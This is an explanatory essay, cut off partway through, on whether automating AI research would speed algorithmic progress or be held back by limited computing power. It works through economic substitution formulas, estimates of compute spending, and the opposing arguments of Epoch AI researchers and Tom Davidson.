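# Researchers or computing power: what algorithmic progress in AI depends on, and what automating AI research would change

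## What goes into better AI algorithms

Developers can make AI models more capable by using more computing power for training or by finding better methods. Researchers use the term *algorithmic progress* for improvements in methods that let a model reach a given capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. "Compute" means the calculations that chips perform, counted in single arithmetic operations, and more loosely the stock of chips itself. Some improvements are new designs, such as the transformer, the type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies today's language models. Others are better training procedures or better training text.

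Improving AI algorithms takes people to come up with ideas and build them, and chips to test them. For a long time developers kept adding both, so nobody had much reason to ask which mattered more. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff. If AI systems came to do all the researchers' work, a company could add researchers by running more copies of a program, but it could still add chips only as fast as factories made them. Whether algorithms would then improve much faster depends on how far the extra researchers could make up for the slower growth in chips.

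### How fast algorithms have improved

Suppose that in 2026 a developer needs 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model that reaches a given score on a test. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match that score with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2027 and 1 × 10^25 in 2028. A developer who still uses 9 × 10^25 operations in 2028 gets a model that would have needed 8.1 × 10^26 with the methods of 2026. That larger number is the training run's *effective compute*, the actual operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

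OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2's skill at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

For some years, the standard estimate has been that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a curve to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. The curve relates a model's error in predicting text to its size and the amount of text it trained on, and an extra term lets each unit of size and text count for more each year. On that fit, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval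 of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues also found that growing compute contributed more to performance over those years than better algorithms did.

Several newer estimates are higher. Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for the research institute Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023–2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a lower guess of about fourfold in 2025, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists beside the older threefold figures.

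Part of the gap comes from what the estimates count. The higher figures are meant to include post-training, the tuning after pre-training that now includes teaching models to reason at length before they answer. But developers publish little about how much compute post-training uses, so even these figures account for it poorly.

MIRI's method also affects its result. For each level of capability, MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. This measures how little compute a developer needs to match a model that already exists. The developer can do this by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the compute used to train the large one isn't counted. DistilBERT, an early model of this kind, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of the compute. This technique helps much less when a company is trying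 to build a model better than any that exists. Trends based on a handful of records are also erratic. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of more than 200 millionfold.

Statistical fits like the threefold estimate tend to assume that every company has equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI reports an objection by the economist Parker Whitfill that this assumption could have made one such estimate up to nine times too fast. Scale also complicates the estimates, because Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested the period's main innovations on small models and found far smaller gains than the historical estimates imply for large ones.

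AI algorithms therefore seem fairly certain to be improving severalfold a year, though the rate seems too uncertain to state more exactly. With updated data, the interval around the old estimate of threefold a year runs from 1.5 to 64. Much of the gain may also come from better training data, so Ho now prefers the term "software progress".

### From an idea to a released model

An engineer might think that a change to the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others, would let a model learn more from the same text. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, can illustrate the cost of training a model. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) assumes that its final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The total would be about $130 million at the low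 ends of those ranges and about $1.2 billion at the high ends.

Developers test an idea at small scale before risking a full training run on it. An engineer first writes the code, which takes labour but almost no compute. She then trains two small models, one with the change and one without, using perhaps a thousandth of the compute of the final run. At GPT-4.5's scale, that would cost between $130,000 and $1.2 million in chip time. She reads the results, looks for bugs, and repeats the comparison with a variant. Most ideas would be dropped at this stage.

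An idea that survives needs a larger test, because success on small models doesn't reliably carry over to large ones. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that helped at small scale and failed at large scale. A *near-frontier experiment* is a test whose compute is a fixed fraction of the largest current training run. For example, a company might set that fraction at a hundredth. If the compute for its biggest run quadruples in a year, the test needs four times as much too. A change goes into the final run only after it passes such a test, together with all the others that passed.

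Every step of the research takes thinking, from coming up with an idea and writing the code to choosing what to test, interpreting the results and deciding whether to continue. This thinking is called *cognitive labour*, whether people or AI systems do it. An *automated researcher* is an AI system that does the work of a human AI researcher without help. Each experiment also takes compute to run. A clever team can save some compute by choosing its tests well, and the main dispute is over how much it can save.

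### Where the compute goes

The engineer's tests and the final run draw on different compute budgets. Developers use *training compute* for the final training runs of released models and *experimental compute* to try out research ideas. *Inference compute* runs finished models, both for customers and for AI research inside the company, so automated researchers would need chips even when they weren't running experiments. Economic models of AI research often have just two inputs, labour and compute. The compute input is called *research compute* and usually means experimental compute. Usage varies, though, and the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, covers AI labour replacing human labour but leaves out experimental compute.

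Developers spend the large majority of their research and development money on experiments. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and so counted $2 billion for research. It added this to the training bill, for a total of $5 billion, because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates research from training. Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training run for each released model. These runs came to about $500 million, or 10 percent of the total. The other 90 percent went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and unreleased models. The figures are approximate because the underlying documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast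 for the last quarter.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used these disclosures to repeat the calculation. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The pattern was much the same as at OpenAI, even though the two companies spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute over about a year, a small fraction of OpenAI's budget. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations performed than of the money spent, because experiments leave chips idle more often, with failed jobs and waiting between runs.

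The word "training" in these accounts can be misleading. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated research compute as one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI. If final training runs used only a tenth of the total, as Epoch estimates, research compute was about nine times training compute. Whitfill and Wu's other estimates still hold as long as the ratio, whatever it was, stayed constant over the years, but they say it may not have.

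OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, but its spending on all research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Far less is known about the inference compute used in research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what developers spend on it. They quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the starting share.

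### Research effort

History doesn't show whether researchers or computing power drove algorithmic progress, because both grew together. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Both are imperfect measures of what goes into research. Headcounts include sales and administrative staff, and the chip figure is global and doesn't track how much computing power the developers set aside for experiments. To calibrate roughly, they assume that staff and chips both triple each year and that algorithms improve at the same rate. Growth in either staff or chips could account for that improvement.

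A standard formula from economics shows how little such a record settles. It combines the two inputs into a single quantity of research effort:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is research compute, L is cognitive labour, and F is the effort they produce together. The *compute weight* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The exponent ρ reflects how easily one input can replace the other. Economists more often express this as the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is below 1 (and ρ is negative), the inputs are complements, like cooks and stoves, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At σ = 1, the formula simplifies to K^γ L^(1−γ).

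This model assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the effort, and that substituting one input for the other stays equally easy however lopsided the mix becomes. The second assumption is a strong one when one input might grow a hundredfold.

For example, if compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weight (γ = 0.5), effort also starts at 1.

| σ | ρ | Effort if labour grows 100-fold and compute stays fixed | Effort if both triple |
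|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | about 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | about 30 | 3 |

The right-hand column roughly represents a past year. Its value is 3 in every row, and would be 3 for any other compute weight. The column before it represents the future in question, in which AI systems supply the labour and the supply of chips stays fixed. Its values differ by a factor of fifteen, and in the first row no amount of labour would raise effort above 2. Analysts can learn about σ only from periods when staff and chips grew at different rates, for example because wages rose while computing got cheaper, and there are few such periods in about ten years of data from a few companies.

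### From effort to better algorithms

A second formula connects research effort with the improvement of algorithms:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and it doubles when the compute needed for a fixed capability halves. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ sets how strongly progress responds to more effort. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, so that doubling the effort less than doubles the progress. The exponent β sets how fast ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whitfill and Wu use the same equation with a constant in front, and write φ for 1 − β.

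Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, F^λ / A^β. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5. A company that quadruples its research effort then doubles the growth rate, since the square root of 4 is 2. Once algorithms are four times as good, improvements are harder to find, and the growth rate halves, returning to its original level despite four times the effort. To keep the growth rate steady in this example, effort has to grow as fast as algorithms improve. The ratio r = λ/β, called the *returns to research effort*, is 1 here.

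With human researchers, the company must hire more people to keep up. With automated ones, research effort could grow without hiring, because more efficient models let the same chips run more copies. If effort rose in proportion to A and r were above 1, each improvement would bring the next one sooner. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, every fourfold gain in A would raise the growth rate by about 15 percent. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, the same gain would lower it by about 13 percent.

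There are two problems with that supposition. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, effort cannot keep rising with the number of researchers. Also, A measures efficiency in training, whereas the number of copies depends on efficiency in running a model, and the two need not improve at the same rate.

### Three answers

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson with introducing the phrase *software intelligence explosion* in 2025. It means accelerating AI progress driven by automated research on software alone, with the stock of chips fixed.

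One view is that limited computing power would cap the gains from automating AI research. Ideas need testing, the tests that matter need a lot of compute, and a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for it. The opposing view is that abundant labour would get around this limit by designing better experiments, learning more from small ones, and finding ways to do more with each chip. Chan and colleagues think the evidence suggests that automation could overcome the obstacles, though they call the evidence on compute mixed.

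The third answer is that progress would speed up only temporarily. AI systems may greatly speed up some parts of the work until the remaining parts limit overall progress, or until there are no more improvements to find. Cunningham and colleagues, who call such episodes "growth spurts", give the example of software that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as fast. Progress could also slow down again, even with plenty of chips, if ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows.

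People who give different answers disagree about σ, which measures how far labour can replace research compute when chips are scarce. They also disagree about why algorithms improved quickly in the past. If the main reason was that training runs kept growing, better researchers with a fixed supply of chips would make slower progress than the historical rate suggests. They disagree too about r, which affects whether an initial gain would sustain itself or fade, and about how much AI systems have already added to AI research, where the most detailed numbers come from the companies that sell those systems.

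## The case that computing power would limit the gains

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett have made the fullest case that a shortage of chips would hold back automated AI research. All three worked at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu co-founded, and later at Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They expect AI to eventually speed up economic growth enormously, but they doubt that a company could bring this about by having AI systems improve their own software on the chips it already has.

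### Too many ideas, too few tests

Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and a company could copy automated researchers much faster than it could add chips. If the workforce grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute. The researchers could choose their tests more carefully, but past some point extra ideas would only add to those waiting to be tested.

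In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett say that a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only thinking. But they think research also needs data from experiments, so any acceleration would last only until an AI company had to get more chips.

Their main evidence is that software has improved about as fast as hardware. In an April 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu said that traditional software had improved by about 30 percent a year, roughly in line with chips. Software progress in AI sped up around the time developers began scaling up their computing power. According to Erdil and Barnett, of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each at about three- to fourfold a year.

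Besiroglu added that new methods tend to come from companies with many chips rather than from universities, and that several of the most important methods make better use of chips. The transformer, for example, can process all the words of a text in parallel during training, and FlashAttention runs the attention mechanism faster on the same hardware.

The number of researchers was growing along with compute, so none of this shows that growing compute caused the progress. Erdil and Barnett accept that the matching growth rates can't show how strongly the two inputs depend on each other. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that when two inputs are complements, a shortage of either can hold a company back, so a badly run company with plenty of chips can lose to a well-run one with fewer. His reply is fair,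 but it weakens Besiroglu's point about companies with many chips, because those companies tend to have strong research teams too.

Patel also cited a survey in which AI researchers said that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make about a third of their usual progress. Erdil objected that a researcher who loses access to chips can still borrow from others who have kept theirs. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has a thirtieth of its usual compute. Besiroglu said that some companies give their training teams different amounts of staff and chips, which might provide relevant data, but they haven't published any. He doubted that even those results would settle much, because companies seldom let staff and chips get far out of balance.

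Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, writes that most of the important software innovations seem to work only at large scale. If so, tests on small models would miss them, and automated researchers would find fewer of them once the supply of chips stopped growing. He also doubts that AI could take over a researcher's whole job much sooner than other computer-based work.

He calls his own arguments for this view "not very strong", and he gives about a 10 percent chance that at some point in the next decade algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. Besiroglu told Patel that if human-level AI arrived in 2027, a software intelligence explosion would be quite likely, because such an early date would mean that software had improved a great deal with few chips. Barnett still saw chips as an obstacle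 in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes him on the "data and compute bottlenecks" in the way of self-improving AI systems.

### How much extra labour could achieve

The formula for research effort makes the argument more exact. Tom Davidson, who rejects the argument, first sets it out in this form in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Let compute K and labour L both start at 1, so that effort F is also 1, and keep K at 1 while L grows:

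F = (γ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows. With ρ = −0.5, for example, it falls from 1 to 0.1 when labour grows a hundredfold, and to about 0.03 when labour grows a thousandfold. As labour grows without limit it approaches zero, which leaves only the compute term:

F_max = γ^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (γ = 0.5) and ρ = −0.5, the limit is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so research effort could never exceed four times its starting level, no matter how many researchers the company added or how clever they were. The table gives effort as a multiple of its starting level.

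| ρ | σ | 1,000 times the labour, γ = 0.5 | Unlimited labour, γ = 0.5 | 1,000 times the labour, γ = 2/3 | Unlimited labour, γ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 6.2 | 58 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| −0.43 | 0.70 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Small changes in ρ can change the limit greatly. Moving from −0.2 to −0.1 squares it, from 32 to 1,024. But a limit that high hardly matters in practice. If labour rose a thousandfold, effort would reach about 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 18 at ρ = −0.1. Even with no limit (ρ = 0), it would reach only 32. But at ρ = −1, just a tenfold rise in labour brings effort to within 10 percent of the limit.

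Raising the compute weight, γ, from a half to two thirds cuts the limit at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6. At the starting point, γ equals compute's share of research spending if the company divides its money between chips and staff in the most productive way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, γ would be about two thirds, and the lower figures on the right of the table would apply.

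### What factories can show about AI research

Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of how easily compute can be substituted for labour in AI research, so they look at other parts of the economy. They cite a 2014 estimate by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. With that elasticity, if wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machinery, factories end up with about 7 percent more machinery per worker. In the analogy, chips correspond to machinery and AI researchers to factory workers.

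An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43 and, with equal weights, to a limit of about 5. (Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets about 6.) Erdil and Barnett conclude that a software intelligence explosion would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude" of improvement in efficiency. They don't show the calculation, but the equation for progress gives a similar answer. Suppose automation raises effort to five times its old level and keeps it there, and the returns to research effort, r, equal 1. Progress speeds up at first, but ideas keep getting harder to find, and growth is back at its original rate once algorithms have become five times as efficient. If algorithms had been improving threefold a year, and λ and β were both 0.5, that fivefold gain would take about a year, compared with about a year and a half without automation.

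Data from factories can't show that the elasticity would stay the same if AI research were automated. Davidson points out that economists usually estimate substitution from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A forecast about automated AI research has to cover a change of a hundredfold or a thousandfold, and small differences within the observed range become very large outside it. If labour doubles while capital stays fixed, the formula gives 38 percent more output with an elasticity of 0.7 and 41 percent more with an elasticity of 1. If labour grows a thousandfold, output rises 4.5-fold with the lower elasticity and 32-fold with the higher one.

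σ also depends on how much time there is to adjust. A factory that doubles its staff this year may not have enough machines for them, but over a decade it can change how it works. Long-run estimates of σ tend to be closer to 1, and the economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms gradually invent production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast automated researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks rather than years. That may be too optimistic, because they might have to run experiments to learn which new research methods work, and those experiments would need chips too.

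The factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. And an AI company can use less compute in ways that have no clear counterpart in a washing machine factory, such as running smaller experiments. For these reasons, Davidson thinks ρ in AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

These replies weaken the figure of 0.7 much more than the broader claim that labour and compute are complements. The economic estimates of ρ that Davidson had heard of are all negative, running from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, they would put the limit anywhere from about 2 to about 100. If compute had a weight of two thirds, the limit would be only 7.6 even at −0.2, the bottom of the range that Davidson favours for AI research. So the analogy gives some reason to expect a limit, but very little indication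 of where it lies.

### Growth through more chips

Even if the argument is right, we can expect AI algorithms to keep improving, because companies will keep buying chips. When compute grows, the limit on research effort becomes K × γ^(1/ρ), so doubling the number of chips doubles the limit. Automation would give research effort a one-off boost, after which effort would grow only as fast as compute. If r were 1 and compute tripled every year, algorithms would become three times as efficient every year, which may be close to the recent rate.

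The money for those chips must come from customers and investors. Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to earn most of it by automating ordinary work. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research and development labour. By their account, US labour productivity grew about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and private research and development contributed only about 0.2 percentage points of that. They concede that such figures could understate the value of research, because much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it.

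They expect a "general automation explosion", in which AI systems gradually take over more kinds of work, the larger economy pays for more chips, and the wide use of AI produces new data to train on. Erdil told Patel that the case for a feedback loop gets "a lot stronger" once hardware grows along with software. On this view, people would notice AI's effects on their jobs well before AI transformed research.

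Erdil used the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, to estimate how long the full automation of remote work might take. He put worldwide wages for all work that could be done remotely at about $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent average rate, but he expected growth to slow and gave a median estimate of about 20 years.

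One of his reasons was that since early 2023 Nvidia's annualised revenue had grown by a steady $20 billion each quarter, rather than by a steady percentage. It has since grown faster. Quarterly revenue rose by about $50 billion in the year to July 2026, to $96.2 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). At the old pace, it would have risen by about $20 billion.

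Growth in hardware and software together can become explosive even when growth in software alone can't. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes this point with a simple model in which AI does all the research and research effort equals software efficiency multiplied by the stock of chips. Effort grows only as fast as efficiency if the stock is fixed, but faster if the stock grows too, which partly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The conditions for explosive growth are therefore much less demanding than for software alone.

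In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to the wider economy. In their model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. Chan and colleagues note that computer chips already work this way, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. In a second loop, AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more research.

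Cunningham and colleagues describe this economic loop in more detail. Higher output pays for more compute for experiments, for training models and for running them, all of which help produce better AI. "Output" can mean that of the whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. The loop is already running for individual companies, since a developer with a better model earns more and buys more chips.

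Growth keeps speeding up if these loops are strong enough together. Suppose, as an invented example, that every 1 percent improvement in algorithms eventually brings a further 0.7 percent through automated research on software. Each round of improvement is then smaller than the last, and the acceleration dies out. But if extra revenue and investment bring another 0.4 percent, the total is 1.1 percent, and each round is larger than the last. A software loop too weak to sustain acceleration by itself can therefore still contribute to an explosion.

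Davidson and Halperin's team ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI did all software research and automation in other sectors reached only 5 percent. The simulation produced a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result is better read as a sign of very rapid acceleration than as a literal forecast.

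The simulation includes gains from other research and from a growing economy, so it doesn't test whether software could take off with a fixed supply of chips. Including those gains fits Erdil and Barnett's view that the wider economy matters. But Erdil thinks the acceleration can begin only after AI has taken over a broad range of work, whereas in the simulation automating 5 percent of the economy is enough. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough, but it may not.

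### Whether the supply of chips can keep growing

More revenue speeds up research only as fast as companies can turn it into working chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives reasons to expect slower growth in computing power. Data centres that need more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, usually take years to build. Crusoe, a data centre developer, planned to expand its site in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts by 2026, two years after construction began. Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts, should take four to five years and open in late 2029 or 2030. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. If each tenfold increase in computing power takes longer to build than the last, annual growth will fall even if money is plentiful.

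Money could also run short. Erdil compares AI with the early internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled each year on average in the 1990s, rising from less than $1 billion to about $800 billion. After the dotcom boom ended, growth became about ten times slower. AI companies could face similar limits, although a technology that can do most kinds of work might have a much larger market than the internet had in 2000.

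In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI is more optimistic and expects compute, investment and energy supply to keep growing exponentially until 2030. It considers a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Construction hasn't stalled so far. xAI's Colossus data centre, which Epoch AI had earlier described as the largest AI supercomputer, used around 300 megawatts. By September 2026, the largest operating site was its successor, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

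If computing power became the limiting input, slower growth in its supply would also slow algorithmic progress. With r at 1, if growth in computing power fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to 1.5-fold a year as well, no matter how many automated researchers a company had.

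## The case that automated researchers would speed progress on fixed computing power

A company that can't get more chips can still change how it uses the ones it has. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks automated researchers would find so many ways to do this that a shortage of chips might not hold them back until AI had already improved enormously. Eth and Davidson (2025) made the original case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, arguing that better algorithms would produce better automated researchers, and that this feedback could outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

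Their calculation set ρ to 0, so compute put no ceiling on research effort. Davidson later thought this was probably a bit too generous. His follow-up for Forethought, which Whitfill and Wu cite as a summary of the debate, addresses the ceiling. He calls it a rough research note and orders his arguments roughly from least to most important.

### Getting more from each chip

Some of Davidson's doubts concern the formula behind the ceiling, which may not hold for changes as large as automation would bring. If it doesn't, compute might limit research either less or more tightly than the formula predicts. He also points out that, in principle, an unlimited number of researchers could replace an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though he admits this wouldn't be feasible. Automated researchers also run on chips, and they would use far more computing power than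 the experiment they replaced.

The formula also doesn't account for how good the researchers are. Davidson cites a survey in which Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers to compare a company where everyone was as good as the median employee with one where everyone was as good as the best. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast at the company with the better researchers. That would be a large gain from talent alone, but the estimate rests on eight people's guesses about hypothetical companies.

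Davidson then considers how fast algorithms would improve if a company had unlimited superintelligent researchers but only today's chips. He finds it implausible that the limit is below ten times the current pace, and somewhat implausible that it is below thirty times. If researchers and compute have equal weights, those limits correspond to a ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2, so he concludes that ρ is probably higher. This conclusion depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, even a tenfold limit requires a ρ of about −0.18. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could answer that the limit really is low.

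His guesses about the limit draw on conversations with AI researchers about specific ways to save compute. One is to choose better experiments. If one experiment in twenty leads to a useful improvement, a team that could recognise half of the failures in advance would get nearly twice as many improvements from the same chips. But even perfect foresight would raise the yield only twentyfold, and researchers learn to predict results largely by running experiments.

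Automated researchers could also watch every run and stop the bad ones early. If 80 of 100 equally large runs were going to fail, and the researchers stopped each failing run a quarter of the way through, the set would use 40 percent of the compute needed to finish every run. The company could then run two and a half times as many experiments with the same compute. But it could make that saving only once. Also, a method that looks poor early in a run may do well by the end.

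Smaller experiments could save much more computing power. If a company can learn what it needs from tests a hundredth of the size, it can run a hundred times as many. Automated researchers might become better at using a series of small tests to predict how a method will perform at full scale. But small tests can mislead, as they often did with GPT-4.5. If a problem appears only in large models, thinking harder about small ones may not reveal it.

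Davidson also argues that research depends on the number of experiments, which can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter. Their size depends on the compute used in the largest training run, so better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them on the same chips.

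Davidson answers that researchers might be able to extrapolate from tests that use a smaller and smaller fraction of a company's compute. He also points out that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If a lack of those experiments limited algorithmic progress, he says, progress would have slowed. This second answer is stronger, but the number of researchers rose over the same years, which may have made up for the drop in experiments. The larger supply of chips may also have led to discoveries that nobody could have made with small models.

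Some improvements may need no large experiments. Developers can write better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task, or they can use a model's work to produce training data for its successor. The formula treats compute as an ingredient of all progress, but Davidson thinks researchers need only one approach that works, and would choose the one that made the best use of abundant labour. This is a good reason to expect labour to be able to replace compute more easily than today's methods suggest. However, that approach would also have to produce enough progress. Scaffolding can't make up for every weakness of the model inside it, and producing training data takes chips.

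### Davidson's estimate

Davidson favours a value of ρ between −0.2 and 0, and he thinks the exact value within that range would matter little until total cognitive labour is about 100,000 times what the human researchers contribute. The formula only partly supports this. With equal weights, a hundredfold rise in labour increases research effort 6-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 10-fold at ρ = 0. A thousandfold rise increases it 10-fold and 32-fold, which is already a large gap, and a 100,000-fold rise increases it 20-fold and 316-fold.

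In the Forethought note, his overall estimate is a "10-40% chance that an SIE [software intelligence explosion] happens despite compute bottlenecks". He defines an SIE as a rise in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, without more hardware. At the older estimate of threefold a year, algorithms would take more than ten years to improve that much. His estimate doesn't cover milder cases, such as three years of progress in one year, and he could consistently think those much more likely.

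Davidson calls these numbers very tentative and isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the final answer. The low end of his range matches Ege Erdil's 10 percent, although Erdil was estimating the chance of a shorter, milder burst.

### The argument from reversal

If an AI company kept all its chips but lost nine tenths of its researchers, or if they all began working at a tenth of their usual speed, most people would expect its progress to slow a great deal. If they are right, it seems natural to conclude that a comparable increase in research labour would speed progress up by about as much.

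The formula shows how this inference can fail. The table shows how research effort changes when labour changes and compute stays fixed, with equal weights.

| ρ | Labour cut 10-fold | Labour raised 10-fold | Labour cut 100-fold | Labour raised 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times lower | 3.2 times higher | 10 times lower | 10 times higher |
| −0.2 | 3.6 times lower | 2.8 times higher | 17 times lower | 6.0 times higher |
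| −0.43 | 4.2 times lower | 2.4 times higher | 27 times lower | 3.7 times higher |
| −1 | 5.5 times lower | 1.8 times higher | about 50 times lower | 2.0 times higher |

The loss and the gain match only in the first row, where compute sets no ceiling. As ρ falls, losing researchers slows progress more and adding them speeds it up less, because chips sit idle when there are too few researchers and researchers wait for chips when there are too many. Returns to labour can therefore be steep below today's staffing and almost flat above it, so someone can consistently expect a severe slowdown from a smaller staff and only a small gain from a larger one.

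### The slow corporation

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) develops the reversal argument by comparing three imaginary companies that have the same total chip time but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
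| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp stands for a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has automated its research, with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with researchers who are fewer, less talented and 50 times slower.

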